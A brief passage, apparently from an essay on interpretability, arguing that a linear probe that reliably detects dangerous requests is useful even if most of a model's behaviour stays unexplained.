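Researchers who take the practical approach don't need the restricted claim to be true either. A linear probe that reliably detects dangerous requests is useful even if no one could ever explain most of what the model does.
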